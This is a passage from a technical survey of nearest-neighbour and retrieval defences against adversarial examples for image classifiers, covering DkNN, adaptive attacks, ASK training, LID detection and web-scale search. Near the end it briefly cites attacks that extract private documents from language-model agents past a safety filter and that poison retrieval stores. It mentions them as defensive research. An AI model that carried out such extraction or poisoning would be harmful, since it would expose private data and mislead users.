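When dense coverage is impossible, errors also occur on the sheet itself. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a synthetic dataset of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions and proved a bound that links any classifier's error rate to the average distance from an input to the nearest error. On such data, most inputs have an error close by even when the error rate is low, including for 1-NN. Good features could reduce the number of dimensions in which each class varies, and therefore the number of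 examples needed, but the resulting safe radius must then be divided by $L$.

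## Do nearest-neighbour classifiers built on a network's features hold up?

Nearest-neighbour classifiers built on an ordinary network's features fail against attacks designed for them. The best-known example, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), lost all its accuracy on handwritten digits about a year after publication, at a perturbation budget its designers had also used. Classifiers built on adversarially trained features keep some robustness, but most of it seems to come from the training, and better attacks have kept lowering estimates of their robustness.

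### How DkNN classifies an image

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, started from the observation that an adversarial example still looks like the right class at the input, but the network's output puts it in the wrong one. Some layer in between must have moved its features closer to those of the wrong class. Checking its nearest neighbours at every layer should expose the change.

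DkNN takes a trained network and stores the features of every training image at every layer. It also needs a calibration set of labelled images that were not used to train the network. It then classifies an input $x$ as follows.

1. Run $x$ through the network and record its features at each layer.
2. At each layer, find the $k$ training images whose features point in the most similar direction (cosine similarity).
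3. For each possible label $j$, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. This count is the nonconformity $\alpha(x,j)$.
4. Compute $p_j(x)$, the share of calibration images whose own nonconformity, for their true label, is at least $\alpha(x,j)$.
5. Predict the label with the highest $p_j(x)$.

The highest $p_j(x)$ is the prediction's credibility, and 1 minus the second-highest is its confidence. Low credibility means the training data do not support any label well. Low confidence means they also support a second label.

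Suppose that a network has three layers and $k=5$, so DkNN consults 15 neighbours. An attacker has altered a handwritten 6 so that the network reads it as a 5, and the neighbours have these labels:

| Layer | Neighbours labelled 6 | Neighbours labelled 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 6 |

The nonconformity is 6 for the label 6, 9 for the label 5 and 15 for any other digit. If ten calibration images have the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, only one score is at least 6 and none is at least 9. DkNN therefore predicts a 6, with a credibility of 0.1 and a confidence of 1. This label is correct, and the low credibility is a sign that something is odd. An ordinary image with one neighbour of a different label would have a credibility of 0.6.

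If the attacker also changes two of the three correct neighbours at layer 2 to 5s, the totals become 7 neighbours with the correct label and 8 with the label 5. DkNN now predicts a 5, again with a credibility of 0.1, although all five neighbours at layer 1 are still correct. Later layers can outvote the early ones, and the defence then depends on someone rejecting the prediction because of its low credibility.

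### The original tests

Papernot and McDaniel used $k=75$ and tested DkNN on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. On unaltered images, its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the underlying network's. They then ran three attacks: FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. BIM is much like PGD without the random start, and the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that fools the network.

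| Dataset | Attack | Network alone | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM, 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM, 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM, 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM, 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM, 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM, 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

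All three attacks targeted the underlying network and ignored the neighbour search, so they were weak tests of DkNN. BIM still fooled it on more than four images in five. The high scores under Carlini-Wagner are probably because that attack looks for a change that only just crosses the network's decision boundary, and a slightly different decision rule can easily undo such a change.

Papernot and McDaniel relied on credibility to catch the remaining errors. On GTSRB, most adversarial examples had a credibility below 0.5, while the network's softmax often gave the wrong class a probability above 0.9 under FGSM and BIM. Credibility was also low for images that belonged to no class. On pictures of letters, the MNIST model's credibility averaged 6%, compared with 33% for the softmax.

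Papernot and McDaniel also designed an adaptive attack, which matches the input's first-layer features to those of a guide image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, and on 70.0% of SVHN images with a budget of 0.1. They argued that the successful images had become ambiguous to people too, so the errors were partly reasonable. That may be true of the examples they printed, but they did not measure how people would label the images, and 70% is a high success rate for an attack that matches one image at one layer.

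### A smooth vote gives the attacker gradients

Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN for MNIST with the same network design and $k=75$. They assumed that the attacker knew everything, including the training images and the calibration set. They thought the earlier adaptive attack was stricter than necessary because it tried to imitate one particular image, when an attacker only needs enough neighbours from a wrong class.

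Since the neighbour vote has no usable gradient, Sitawarin and Wagner replaced its hard cut-off with a smooth curve. Suppose an image votes if its distance $d$ from the input is below 1. As $d$ falls from 1.3 to 1.2, the real vote stays at zero, but the soft vote $1/(1+e^{4(d-1)})$ rises from 0.23 to 0.31, which shows the attacker that the input is moving the right way. Gradient descent can then optimise the sum of the soft votes across all layers. The actual DkNN evaluates the finished image, so the approximation affects only the search.

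| Attack on DkNN | Accuracy | Mean $\ell_2$ change | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.83% | – | 0.66 |
| Guide image, $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.660 | 0.08 |
| Smooth vote, $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.476 | 0.10 |
| Guide image, $\ell_2$ | 16.02% | 3.459 | 0.02 |
| Smooth vote, $\ell_2$ | 0.00% | 2.164 | 0.05 |
| Smooth vote, $\ell_2$ near 3.5 | 0.59% | 3.375 | 0.38 |

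At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2, DkNN looked robust under the old adaptive attack, but the new one made it misclassify more than four in five images. At 0.3, accuracy fell to zero. Among the neighbours that Sitawarin and Wagner show, most at the first layer had the right class, but almost all at the last layer had the wrong one, as in the worked example.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, got usable gradients another way, by training a small network to predict the mix of labels among an input's neighbours and running FGSM or BIM through it. Against DkNN on MNIST, this reduced accuracy under BIM from 16.80% to 5.97%, and to 5.71% in their best reported result. Those attacks followed the original DkNN settings, with a budget of 0.25, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 17.44% at 0.2. The small network didn't always strengthen the attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a single-layer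 kNN had 5.82% accuracy under plain BIM and 7.54% under BIM with the network.

Even these results are upper bounds on DkNN's robustness, because nobody can check every possible set of neighbours. Yang and colleagues count one region for each set, which comes to about $10^{249}$ regions per layer with 60,000 images and $k=75$.

### What does it cost to reject suspicious inputs?

Most of the successful examples in the $\ell_\infty$ test had a credibility below 0.1, so rejecting everything below that threshold would catch them. But it would also reject ordinary images, and Sitawarin and Wagner found that accuracy on unaltered images would fall from 98.83% to 91.15%, which is very low for MNIST. Moreover, 28% of the adversarial examples made with a budget of 0.2 and 43% of those made with 0.3 would still pass. Given the accuracies above, roughly 23% and 43% of attacked images, respectively, would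 get a wrong label and no warning.

DkNN rejects some ordinary images because of how it defines credibility. An image's credibility is based on its rank among the calibration images, so if new ordinary images resemble the calibration images, a threshold of $t$ can reject up to a share $t$ of them. This fits the results of Li, Chen and colleagues, who used a threshold of 0.5 and caught 71.42% of their adversarial examples at one attack size but rejected 47.54% of ordinary images.

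Sitawarin and Wagner expected the defence to reject more ordinary images on SVHN and GTSRB than on MNIST, because more of them have low credibility. At a threshold of 0.1, the rejection rate should stay near 10% on these datasets too, because the calibration images come from the same dataset and are just as hard. At higher thresholds, the rate should be higher than on MNIST, where about 55% of ordinary images had a credibility above 0.9, probably because all or nearly all their neighbours agreed. Harder datasets have fewer such images.

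An attacker can also aim for high credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner did not, yet the average credibility of their adversarial examples rose from 0.05 to 0.38 when they allowed larger $\ell_2$ changes. Li, Chen and colleagues reached a credibility of 0.46 with an average change of 3.005. Low credibility is therefore a better warning than a softmax score, but it doesn't reliably reveal an attack.

### Are raw pixels safer than features?

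Sitawarin and Wagner also attacked kNN on raw pixels, and it seemed far more robust than DkNN. It kept 85.14% accuracy under the smooth-vote attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2, compared with 17.44% for DkNN at the same budget and pixel scale. The $\ell_2$ attacks penalised large changes but had no fixed budget, so their distances matter more than the accuracies. The average $\ell_2$ size of successful changes was 6.565 for kNN on raw pixels, about three times the 2.164 for DkNN.

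Part of this gap comes from a weak attack on the raw-pixel classifier. In their next paper, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) slightly modified the attack and fooled raw-pixel kNN with an average change of only 3.14. The two classifiers may not have been identical, since their accuracies on unaltered images were 95.74% and 94.57%, but a small difference in set-up is unlikely to halve the change needed. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, which improves the attack further, also found that the original version made larger changes than necessary.

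The 85.14% figure is also doubtful. Wang, Liu and colleagues point out that attacks built on a smooth approximation of the vote cannot find the smallest perturbation, so the attack behind this figure may have missed adversarial examples within its budget. In *ASK*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used a newer method to attack raw-pixel kNN with $k=10$ on MNIST. Accuracy fell to 77.2% at a budget of 40/255 (about 0.16) and to 70.3% at 60/255 (about 0.24).

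Still, 70.3% is four times DkNN's accuracy at a smaller budget, so the features must explain much of the gap. Sitawarin and Wagner's second paper has the fairest comparison, which used the same attack, the same distance and $k=75$ on raw pixels and on the features of an ordinary network. Fooling kNN took an average change of 3.14 on the pixels and 2.11 on the features.

### Training better features

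The second paper attempted a defence that dropped the credibility score and searched for neighbours at only one layer. Sitawarin and Wagner froze a trained network, took the features at its third convolutional layer, and gave each input the majority label of its 75 nearest neighbours. They compared features from networks trained in different ways. The last column of the table shows how much a small change in the pixels can be magnified at that layer, averaged over a thousand images.

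| Features (MNIST) | Accuracy, no attack | Mean $\ell_2$ change to fool kNN | Local stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 94.57% | 3.14 | 1 |
| Ordinary classifier | 98.70% | 2.11 | 26.24 |
| Soft-nearest-neighbour training | 99.40% | 1.71 | 37.83 |
| Variational autoencoder | 96.80% | 2.09 | 2.12 |
| Autoencoder | 95.09% | 3.07 | 1.47 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 97.26% | 3.04 | 1.76 |
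| Adversarially trained autoencoder | 96.41% | 3.02 | 0.29 |

The paper's headline figure for MNIST, 3.07, comes from the autoencoder, a network trained without labels to compress an image and reconstruct it with as little squared error as possible. Sitawarin and Wagner compare this with the 2.3 reported in the paper on the best earlier defence. But using raw pixels was slightly more robust than using the autoencoder, which improved accuracy by half a percentage point.

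The adversarially trained classifier offered a better compromise, with 97.26% accuracy and nearly the same average distance. Without kNN, its output layer had 94.70% accuracy and an average distance of 2.91. The network therefore had most of its robustness without the neighbour search, which mainly improved accuracy.

Soft-nearest-neighbour training pulls images of the same class together in feature space. It gave the best accuracy on ordinary images but the least robustness, because its features were the most sensitive to small pixel changes. Compact classes also failed to protect the networks that Su and colleagues attacked. Networks with low stretch were usually more robust in these tests, but the variational autoencoder was an exception, and stretch has to be weighed against the distance between classes.

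kNN on the network adversarially trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget showed signs of gradient masking. It seemed very robust to the smooth attack, but a much slower attack that uses only the predicted labels fooled it with an average change of about 2.0 on the first hundred test images. The autoencoder and the classifier trained on $\ell_2$ attacks showed no such problem under the same check.

For CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and Wagner used a small residual network, trained either normally or on adversarial examples from eight gradient steps of size 0.05.

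| Network | Classifier | No attack | Mean $\ell_2$ change | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Own output | 92.99% | 0.21 | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary | kNN | 93.01% | 0.14 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | Own output | 80.45% | 1.24 | 68.5% | 27.1% |
| Adversarially trained | kNN | 79.45% | 2.30 | 74.5% | 51.5% |

On ordinary features, adding kNN made the network easier to fool. On adversarially trained features, it almost doubled the average distance an image had to be moved to fool the network, to 2.30. This average overstates the gain for a typical image because some images need very large changes. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, the gain was only six percentage points.

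Even those six points are uncertain, because the two classifiers were tested with different attacks. Sitawarin and Wagner attacked the network's own output with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which follows its true gradients, but attacked kNN with an approximation that they say probably misses the smallest changes that would fool it. They report no label-only check on CIFAR-10. Nobody appears to have published a re-test of this exact model, but later attacks on similar ones suggest that 2.30 is too high.

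### A version with a guarantee

Sitawarin and Wagner also built a 1-NN classifier that is guaranteed to resist any attack within a certain radius. They used an autoencoder whose encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it never increases the distance between two inputs. The safe radius from the previous section, half the difference between the distances to the nearest wrong-class and right-class examples, can therefore be computed from feature distances and still hold for pixel changes. They trained the autoencoder on the reconstruction error plus a term that pushed different classes apart, up to a set limit.

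| Layer (MNIST) | Accuracy, no attack | Mean guaranteed radius | Guaranteed at 0.5 | Guaranteed at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 96.83% | 0.96 | 81.0% | 40.6% |
| First | 97.01% | 0.86 | 80.0% | 35.7% |
| Second | 97.23% | 0.78 | 76.5% | 26.8% |
| Third | 97.45% | 0.43 | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| Last (bottleneck) | 97.52% | 0.39 | 26.7% | 0.0% |

Accuracy rose slightly with each layer, but the robustness guarantee weakened. The encoder couldn't increase distances but could shrink them, and it brought the classes closer together at every layer. Comparing pixels directly, without a network, gave the strongest guarantee.

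The first-layer version is probably more robust than its guarantee indicates, since the heuristic attack needed an average change of 1.82, about twice the guaranteed 0.86. Its true robustness lies between these two values.

### A stronger attack on adversarially trained features

Wang, Chen and colleagues gave the attacker a better loss to follow. For each class $c$, their method finds the $K$ stored examples of that class nearest to the original input and averages their similarity to the altered input. If $S_c$ is the exponential of this average, the adversarial soft kNN (ASK) loss for an image of class $y$ is, in simplified form,

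$$L=-\log\frac{S_y}{\sum_c S_c}.$$

The loss grows as the input moves away from its own class and towards another class. It has the same form as the usual cross-entropy, so the attacker can maximise it with PGD.

One test of DkNN used five neighbours per layer on a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255. All attacks had a budget of 8/255 and ran for 20 steps.

| Layers searched by DkNN | Sitawarin and Wagner's attack | AdvKNN | ASK |
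|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3 | 60.7% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| Block 4 | 50.8% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 54.9% | 54.1% | 41.0% |

Evaluations with the older attacks had overstated robust accuracy by 13 to 26 percentage points. ASK was also about 20 times faster. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, DkNN's robust accuracy under the three attacks was 58.4%, 50.5% and 34.5% when it searched both blocks.

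Hiding the set-up from the attacker helped little. When DkNN searched block 4 and the attacker guessed block 3, accuracy was 55.2% instead of 36.7%. But an attacker who targeted both blocks at once reduced it to 37.1%. The attack also worked when the attacker's number of neighbours differed from the classifier's.

Among images on which the ASK attack failed, 87% had 50 unanimous neighbours before the attack, compared with 23% of those on which it succeeded. Neighbour agreement on an unaltered image is therefore a useful sign of how hard the image will be to attack, although agreement after an attack can be misleading.

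### Training against the neighbour attack

Wang, Chen and colleagues also turned the ASK loss into a defence. Their training uses two kinds of adversarial example. One maximises the network's usual cross-entropy, and the other maximises the ASK loss at block 4. The network then learns to lower both losses, which draws attacked images back towards stored examples of their own class. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

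| Classifier | Attack | Adversarial training | ASK defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own output | PGD | 31.65% | 40.36% |
| kNN at block 4 | ASK | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| kNN at blocks 3 and 4 | ASK | 41.0% | 45.9% |

The defence improved robust accuracy in every row, and more attack steps barely changed the result. At block 4, accuracy fell from 43.6% after 20 steps to 42.87% after 100. But the baseline was fairly weak because it was trained on perturbations half as large as those in the test. Compared with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, the defence's robust accuracy was seven points higher when DkNN searched both blocks but less than one point higher at block 3 alone.

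Comparing the rows suggests that the neighbour vote adds 3 to 9 points to the network's own robustness. This gain is less certain than the one from training, because PGD uses the network's real gradients while ASK uses those of a substitute for the vote. The last improvement in such substitutes removed at least 13 points of robustness. The reported tests include neither AutoAttack nor a gradient-free attack.

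### Detecting attacks from the distances alone

A related defence uses only the spread of the neighbours' distances, not their labels. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the input. If 10 stored examples lie within a distance of 1 and 40 lie within a distance of 2, doubling the radius multiplies the count by $2^2$, so the data around the input are roughly two-dimensional. If 320 lie within a distance of 2, the multiplier is $2^5$ and the LID is five.

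Ma, Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples had a higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than ordinary images, as one might expect of points pushed off the data manifold. They trained a logistic regression on the LID at every layer to tell the two groups apart. They also tried an adaptive attack that lowered the LID while changing the label. When the detector used one layer, the attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images, and when it used all layers, the attack always failed.

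Athalye and colleagues took this failure as a sign that the search had got stuck, since the attack had no limit on the size of its changes. They dropped the LID term and used the Carlini-Wagner attack just to make examples that the network misclassified with high confidence. These examples also fooled the detector.

The detector performed poorly even on attacks it was trained on. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) reports that it mostly caught fewer than half of the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and about 35% to 60% on MNIST. It did well only on low-confidence examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, catching roughly 89% on CIFAR-10. It caught 42% of those from EAD, a related attack that tends to concentrate its changes in fewer pixels. Training the detector on examples with five levels of confidence made it worse, with detection rates below 45% for every attack.

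### Features from large pretrained models

The features in all these experiments came from small networks trained on the same dataset they were tested on. Large pretrained models now offer much better features. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2 learned from images without labels. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes kNN as a usual way to build a classifier on such features. The main alternative is to compare an input with each class's average feature vector, or prototype. A prototype classifier is a linear function of the features, so an attacker can run PGD on it directly, without needing a substitute for the kNN vote.

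Recent robustness tests of these models address other questions. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures how far CLIP and DINOv2 features move under ordinary changes such as JPEG compression. Features that are stable under those changes could still move far when an attacker chooses the worst change.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) is more relevant because it studies the distances that a neighbour search would depend on. It fine-tuned CLIP, DINO and DINOv2 on adversarial examples from ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The resulting distances agreed better with people's judgements of which images look alike. These models are promising feature extractors for a nearest-neighbour defence, given how much adversarial training helped in the earlier experiments. No test from 2025 or 2026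 is known to have attacked a kNN classifier built on them.

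## Does searching a very large image collection help?

Searching a very large image collection helps against an attacker who ignores the search, but gives little protection against one who targets it and has the same images. Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) tested searches of up to 50 billion photographs in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*. DkNN searched only its network's training images.

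### Classifying the neighbours instead of the image

Dubey and colleagues assumed that an adversarial perturbation pushes an image off the data manifold. Their defence moves the image back by replacing it with real photographs that have similar features. It classifies an image in four steps.

1. Run the image through a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, take the features at a late layer, and compress them to 256 numbers.
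2. Find the 50 stored images whose features are closest in Euclidean distance.
3. Look up the class probabilities that the network computed in advance for each of those 50 images.
4. Take a weighted average of the probabilities and predict the class with the highest average.

The stored images need no human labels, because the defence uses the network's own predictions instead. An approximate search takes milliseconds, even among billions of images. The network never classifies the altered image itself, so an attacker can change the answer only by changing which neighbours the search returns.

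Web photographs often show things that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the network's predictions for them are close to guesses. The best weighting formula therefore favours neighbours with confident predictions. If $\hat s_1\ge\hat s_2\ge\dots$ are a neighbour's class probabilities in descending order, its weight is

$$w=\sum_{m=2}^{21}(\hat s_1-\hat s_m)^3 .$$

Suppose the network gives one neighbour a probability of 0.9 for "panda" and 0.1 for "gibbon". That neighbour's weight is $0.8^3+19\times0.9^3\approx14.4$. For a second neighbour, the network splits the probability equally among five classes, so the weight is $16\times0.2^3\approx0.13$. The first neighbour, which the network classifies more confidently, counts about 110 times as much.

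Dubey and colleagues also tried equal weights and weights based on entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy would give these two neighbours similar weights, 6.6 and 5.3. With a billion web images, accuracy under attack was 41.5% with equal weights, 42.9% with entropy weights and 46.2% with the formula above. With ImageNet's own training images, the choice of weights made almost no difference, probably because the network had already learned those images and was confident about nearly all of them.

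### Accuracy when the attacker ignores the search

The main tests used 10 steps of PGD with a normalised $\ell_2$ distance of 0.06, meaning that the $\ell_2$ norm of the change was 6% of the image's. If every pixel has a value of 0.5, this allows each one to change by 0.03, which is about the same as the 8/255 limit common for CIFAR-10.

In Dubey and colleagues' grey-box setting, the attacker has the ResNet-50 that makes the predictions and attacks it as if there were no search. In their black-box setting, the attacker computes the perturbation on a smaller network, ResNet-18, and hopes that it transfers. The table shows top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct.

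| Images searched | No attack | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 1.3 million, ImageNet training set | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| 100 million, from Flickr | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| 1 billion, targeted | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 50 billion, random | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

The targeted collection contained only social-media images with hashtags that matched ImageNet's classes. It did better than a random collection of 50 billion images, which was 50 times its size, but the comparison is confounded because Dubey and colleagues compressed the larger collection's features more heavily to save storage.

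With the billion targeted images, the defence raised accuracy under grey-box attack from 3.8% to 46.2%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by eight points. Much of the benefit of a larger collection came from better classification in general. The defence kept 61% of its ordinary accuracy under grey-box attack with the ImageNet images, and 68% with the billion targeted images. If that share had stayed at 61%, accuracy under attack would still have risen from 28.6% to about 41%, or roughly 13 of the 17.6 points gained.

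The grey-box attack was much more damaging than the black-box one, although the two were almost equally effective against the undefended network. This is probably because the search features also come from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so an attack on the classifier disturbs the search too. Dubey and colleagues suggest making the two networks less alike.

They compared their defence with several others under the same attacks:

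| Defence | No attack | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of 1 billion targeted images | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| Averaging predictions over several crops | 65.2% | 45.6% | 51.2% |
| Smoothing (total variation minimisation) | 63.5% | 33.8% | 59.7% |
| Image quilting | 41.4% | 37.9% | 61.8% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 55.7% | 27.9% | 34.8% |
| RaCNN, a retrieval-augmented network (ResNet-18) | 60.9% | 25.9% | – |

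Cropping came within 0.6 points of the billion-image search in the grey-box setting and needs no image collection. Image quilting, which rebuilds an image from similar patches of ordinary images, did best in the black-box setting.

This ranking is weak evidence of which defence would survive a determined attacker. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that other researchers had already circumvented the smoothing and quilting defences, and had also broken adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training, by running PGD for more steps.

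### More images and earlier layers

Accuracy under attack rose roughly with the logarithm of the collection's size, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling added one point, going from a billion images to a trillion would add only ten.

One reason for such slow returns is that dense coverage takes a very large number of images. A billion images is about 770 times the size of the ImageNet training set, but if features vary in ten dimensions, that increase does not quite halve the typical distance to the nearest stored image. Images of other classes also get closer, so the safe radius may grow even more slowly.

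Dubey and colleagues varied three other parts of the defence:

- **Number of neighbours.** Using more neighbours improved accuracy, but the gains levelled off at about 50.
- **Choice of images.** At equal size and with the same features, targeted collections beat random ones by one to four points.
- **Layer.** Features from earlier layers lost less accuracy as the attack grew stronger, but they classified unaltered images worse.

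The layer result fits the earlier point that stretching compounds from layer to layer. But early features also respond to differences unrelated to an image's class, so the neighbours they find are less useful. Dubey and colleagues used a late layer for their main results, so they gave up some robustness for accuracy.

### Attacks on the search itself

Dubey and colleagues then designed two attacks that take the defence into account. Both begin by finding the original image's 50 nearest neighbours in a collection the attacker holds, then keep that set fixed for 10 steps.

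The first attack is designed to fool the network on both the image and its neighbours. At each step, it adds up the gradients that would raise the loss on the 50 neighbours, gives the sum a small weight, and combines it with the usual gradient for the image. Because the attack changes only the image, the extra term helps only if a change that would fool the network on the neighbours also happens to alter the search results.

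The second attack targets the search directly by pushing the image's features away from those of its neighbours. If $g$ is the feature extractor, $x^*$ the altered image and $x_1,\dots,x_{50}$ the neighbours, it maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{50}\|g(x^*)-g(x_i)\|^2=50\,\|g(x^*)-\bar g\|^2+\text{constant},$$

where $\bar g$ is the average of the neighbours' features. The attack therefore amounts to moving away from a single point. Once the image's features are far enough from that point, the search returns different photographs.

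In the white-box test, the attacker had access to the network, the feature extractor and the defender's full collection of a billion targeted images. Dubey and colleagues plot accuracy against attack strength without listing the values. They conclude that the defence "only provides limited robustness", and elsewhere in the paper they say that it breaks in this setting.

Even these curves are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and probably loose ones. The second attack moves an image away from its neighbours but, unlike the ASK attack on DkNN, doesn't move it towards another class, so the image may end up among other photographs of the same thing. The attack also takes only ten steps and keeps the set of neighbours fixed, so a longer search might lower accuracy further.

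### Can the collection stay secret?

The defence did better when the attacker lacked the defender's images. In one experiment, the defender searched 500 million images and the attacker had a random subset of them. Accuracy fell as the subset grew. In another experiment, both sides had 500 million images, and the researchers varied how many images the two collections shared. The defence worked when the overlap was small, but accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap increased.

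Dubey and colleagues accept that relying on a hidden collection is insecure against an attacker who knows everything. They argue it may still be practical, because an outsider would struggle to obtain the same hundreds of millions of images. The defender can also choose the images at random. If the defender and the attacker each independently draw a billion images from a pool of 50 billion, only about 2% of the images in one collection will also be in the other.

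The defence works better with images chosen to match the task, but choosing them this way leaves fewer to draw from. If only two billion suitable images exist, two independent draws of a billion will have about half their images in common. Each additional image that an attacker obtains can also weaken the defence a little, whereas an encryption key still protects a message when an attacker knows part of it.

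The attacker may not need the collection. Wiyatno and colleagues suggest attacking this defence by matching the image's features to those of a guide image from another class, as Papernot and McDaniel did against DkNN. This requires the feature extractor and one suitable photograph. If the altered image has almost the same features as a photograph of a dog, the search will return neighbours of the dog photograph from any large collection. The overlap experiments show that keeping the collection secret hampers an attack that relies on the stored neighbours, but Dubey and colleagues did not test whether it would hamper this one.

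The steep effect of overlap is slightly odd, because two separate random samples of 500 million images should contain similar neighbours for most photographs, and the second attack depends only on the average of those neighbours. This may be because the attack overfits to particular images, in which case a better attack would need less overlap.

Attackers can sometimes extract private data by querying the system that retrieves it. *SNAPRAG* (2026) attacked language-model agents that answer questions from a private set of documents. It recovered 50.7% of one agent's documents, although a safety filter blocked 40.8% of its queries. An image classifier would be much harder to exploit this way, because it returns only a class, not the images it retrieved.

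A collection drawn from public photographs creates a second risk, because an attacker can upload images for the defender to collect. Recent studies have tested this on systems that retrieve images to help a model answer questions. In *Vis-Poison* (2026), the search returned planted images from stores of 30,000 items in 57% to 88% of cases. In one of the two types of system tested, the rate fell as the store grew, so it could be much lower with a billion images.

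Retrieving more images offers some protection, but *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) found that attackers can adapt. Retrieving five images instead of one weakened an attack designed for one. A version designed for five, using only 10% of the stored items, defeated the defence when the search used one of the CLIP models. With 50 neighbours, an attacker would probably have to plant many images to outweigh the genuine ones.

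### Retrieval defences since 2025

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the web-scale experiment with stronger attacks. Researchers still use large image collections, but to handle natural differences between datasets. *RA-TTA* retrieves images from a web-scale database to help vision-language models, which link images with text, when test images differ from their training data. *Test Time Retrieval Augmented Adaptation for Vision Language Models* (2025) does something similar for CLIP. Good results on such differences don't show that either method resists an attacker.

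Some recent defences search a store of known attacks instead of ordinary photographs. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) detects adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns confined to one part of an image. It retrieves similar patches from a database and gives them to a vision-language model, which judges whether the image contains an attack. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (2026) applies the same idea to text prompts meant to bypass a language model's safety rules. Defenders can add new attacks to such a store without retraining the model. The obvious adaptive attack is a patch designed to look unlike anything in the store, but no published test of the patch defence against such an attack was found.

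Recent attacks on feature searches support the view that the feature extractor matters more than the collection. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* altered query images by up to 4/255 per pixel and searched 15,000 photographs for their nearest neighbours. In the examples shown, an adversarially trained CLIP model still found sensible neighbours, but DreamSim, an image-similarity measure that had worked well on the unaltered queries, did not.

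*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attack on systems that detect manufacturing defects by measuring how far parts of an image are from stored examples of normal products. The attack used a small network trained to predict those distances, which gave the attacker usable gradients. Much the same method worked against DkNN in 2019. The paper also proposes a defence that leaves the large pretrained model unchanged.

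Newer defences for CLIP often use no database. *ATAC* (2025) corrects an image's features using altered copies of the image, and reports "nontrivial robustness even against adaptive attacks". *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) averages the features of noisy copies and adjusts the amount of noise for each image. These methods have no image collection to keep secret, but every copy they use comes from an image the attacker has already altered.

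## What happens when interpolation and nearest neighbours are combined?

Combining interpolation with nearest neighbours makes a network harder to fool with attacks that ignore part of the defence, and the neighbour search seems to account for most of the gain. Mixup Inference, a related defence, lost nearly all of its gain when outside researchers attacked the whole defence.

### How RaCNN classifies an image

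The retrieval-augmented convolutional neural network (RaCNN) is the most direct combination of interpolation and nearest neighbours. Zhao and Cho (2018) introduced it in a preprint, *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*. The 2019 conference version, *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks against Adversarial Examples*, added stronger attacks. RaCNN searches for an input's neighbours and replaces the input with a blend of real examples, which is meant to handle adversarial examples off the data manifold. The mixing is meant to make the classifier change gradually between real examples, so that it can also handle adversarial examples on the manifold.

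RaCNN classifies an image $x$ in five steps.

1. Run $x$ through a fixed feature extractor $\phi'$ and find the $K$ stored images with the closest features.
2. Run $x$ and those $K$ images through a second extractor, $\phi$.
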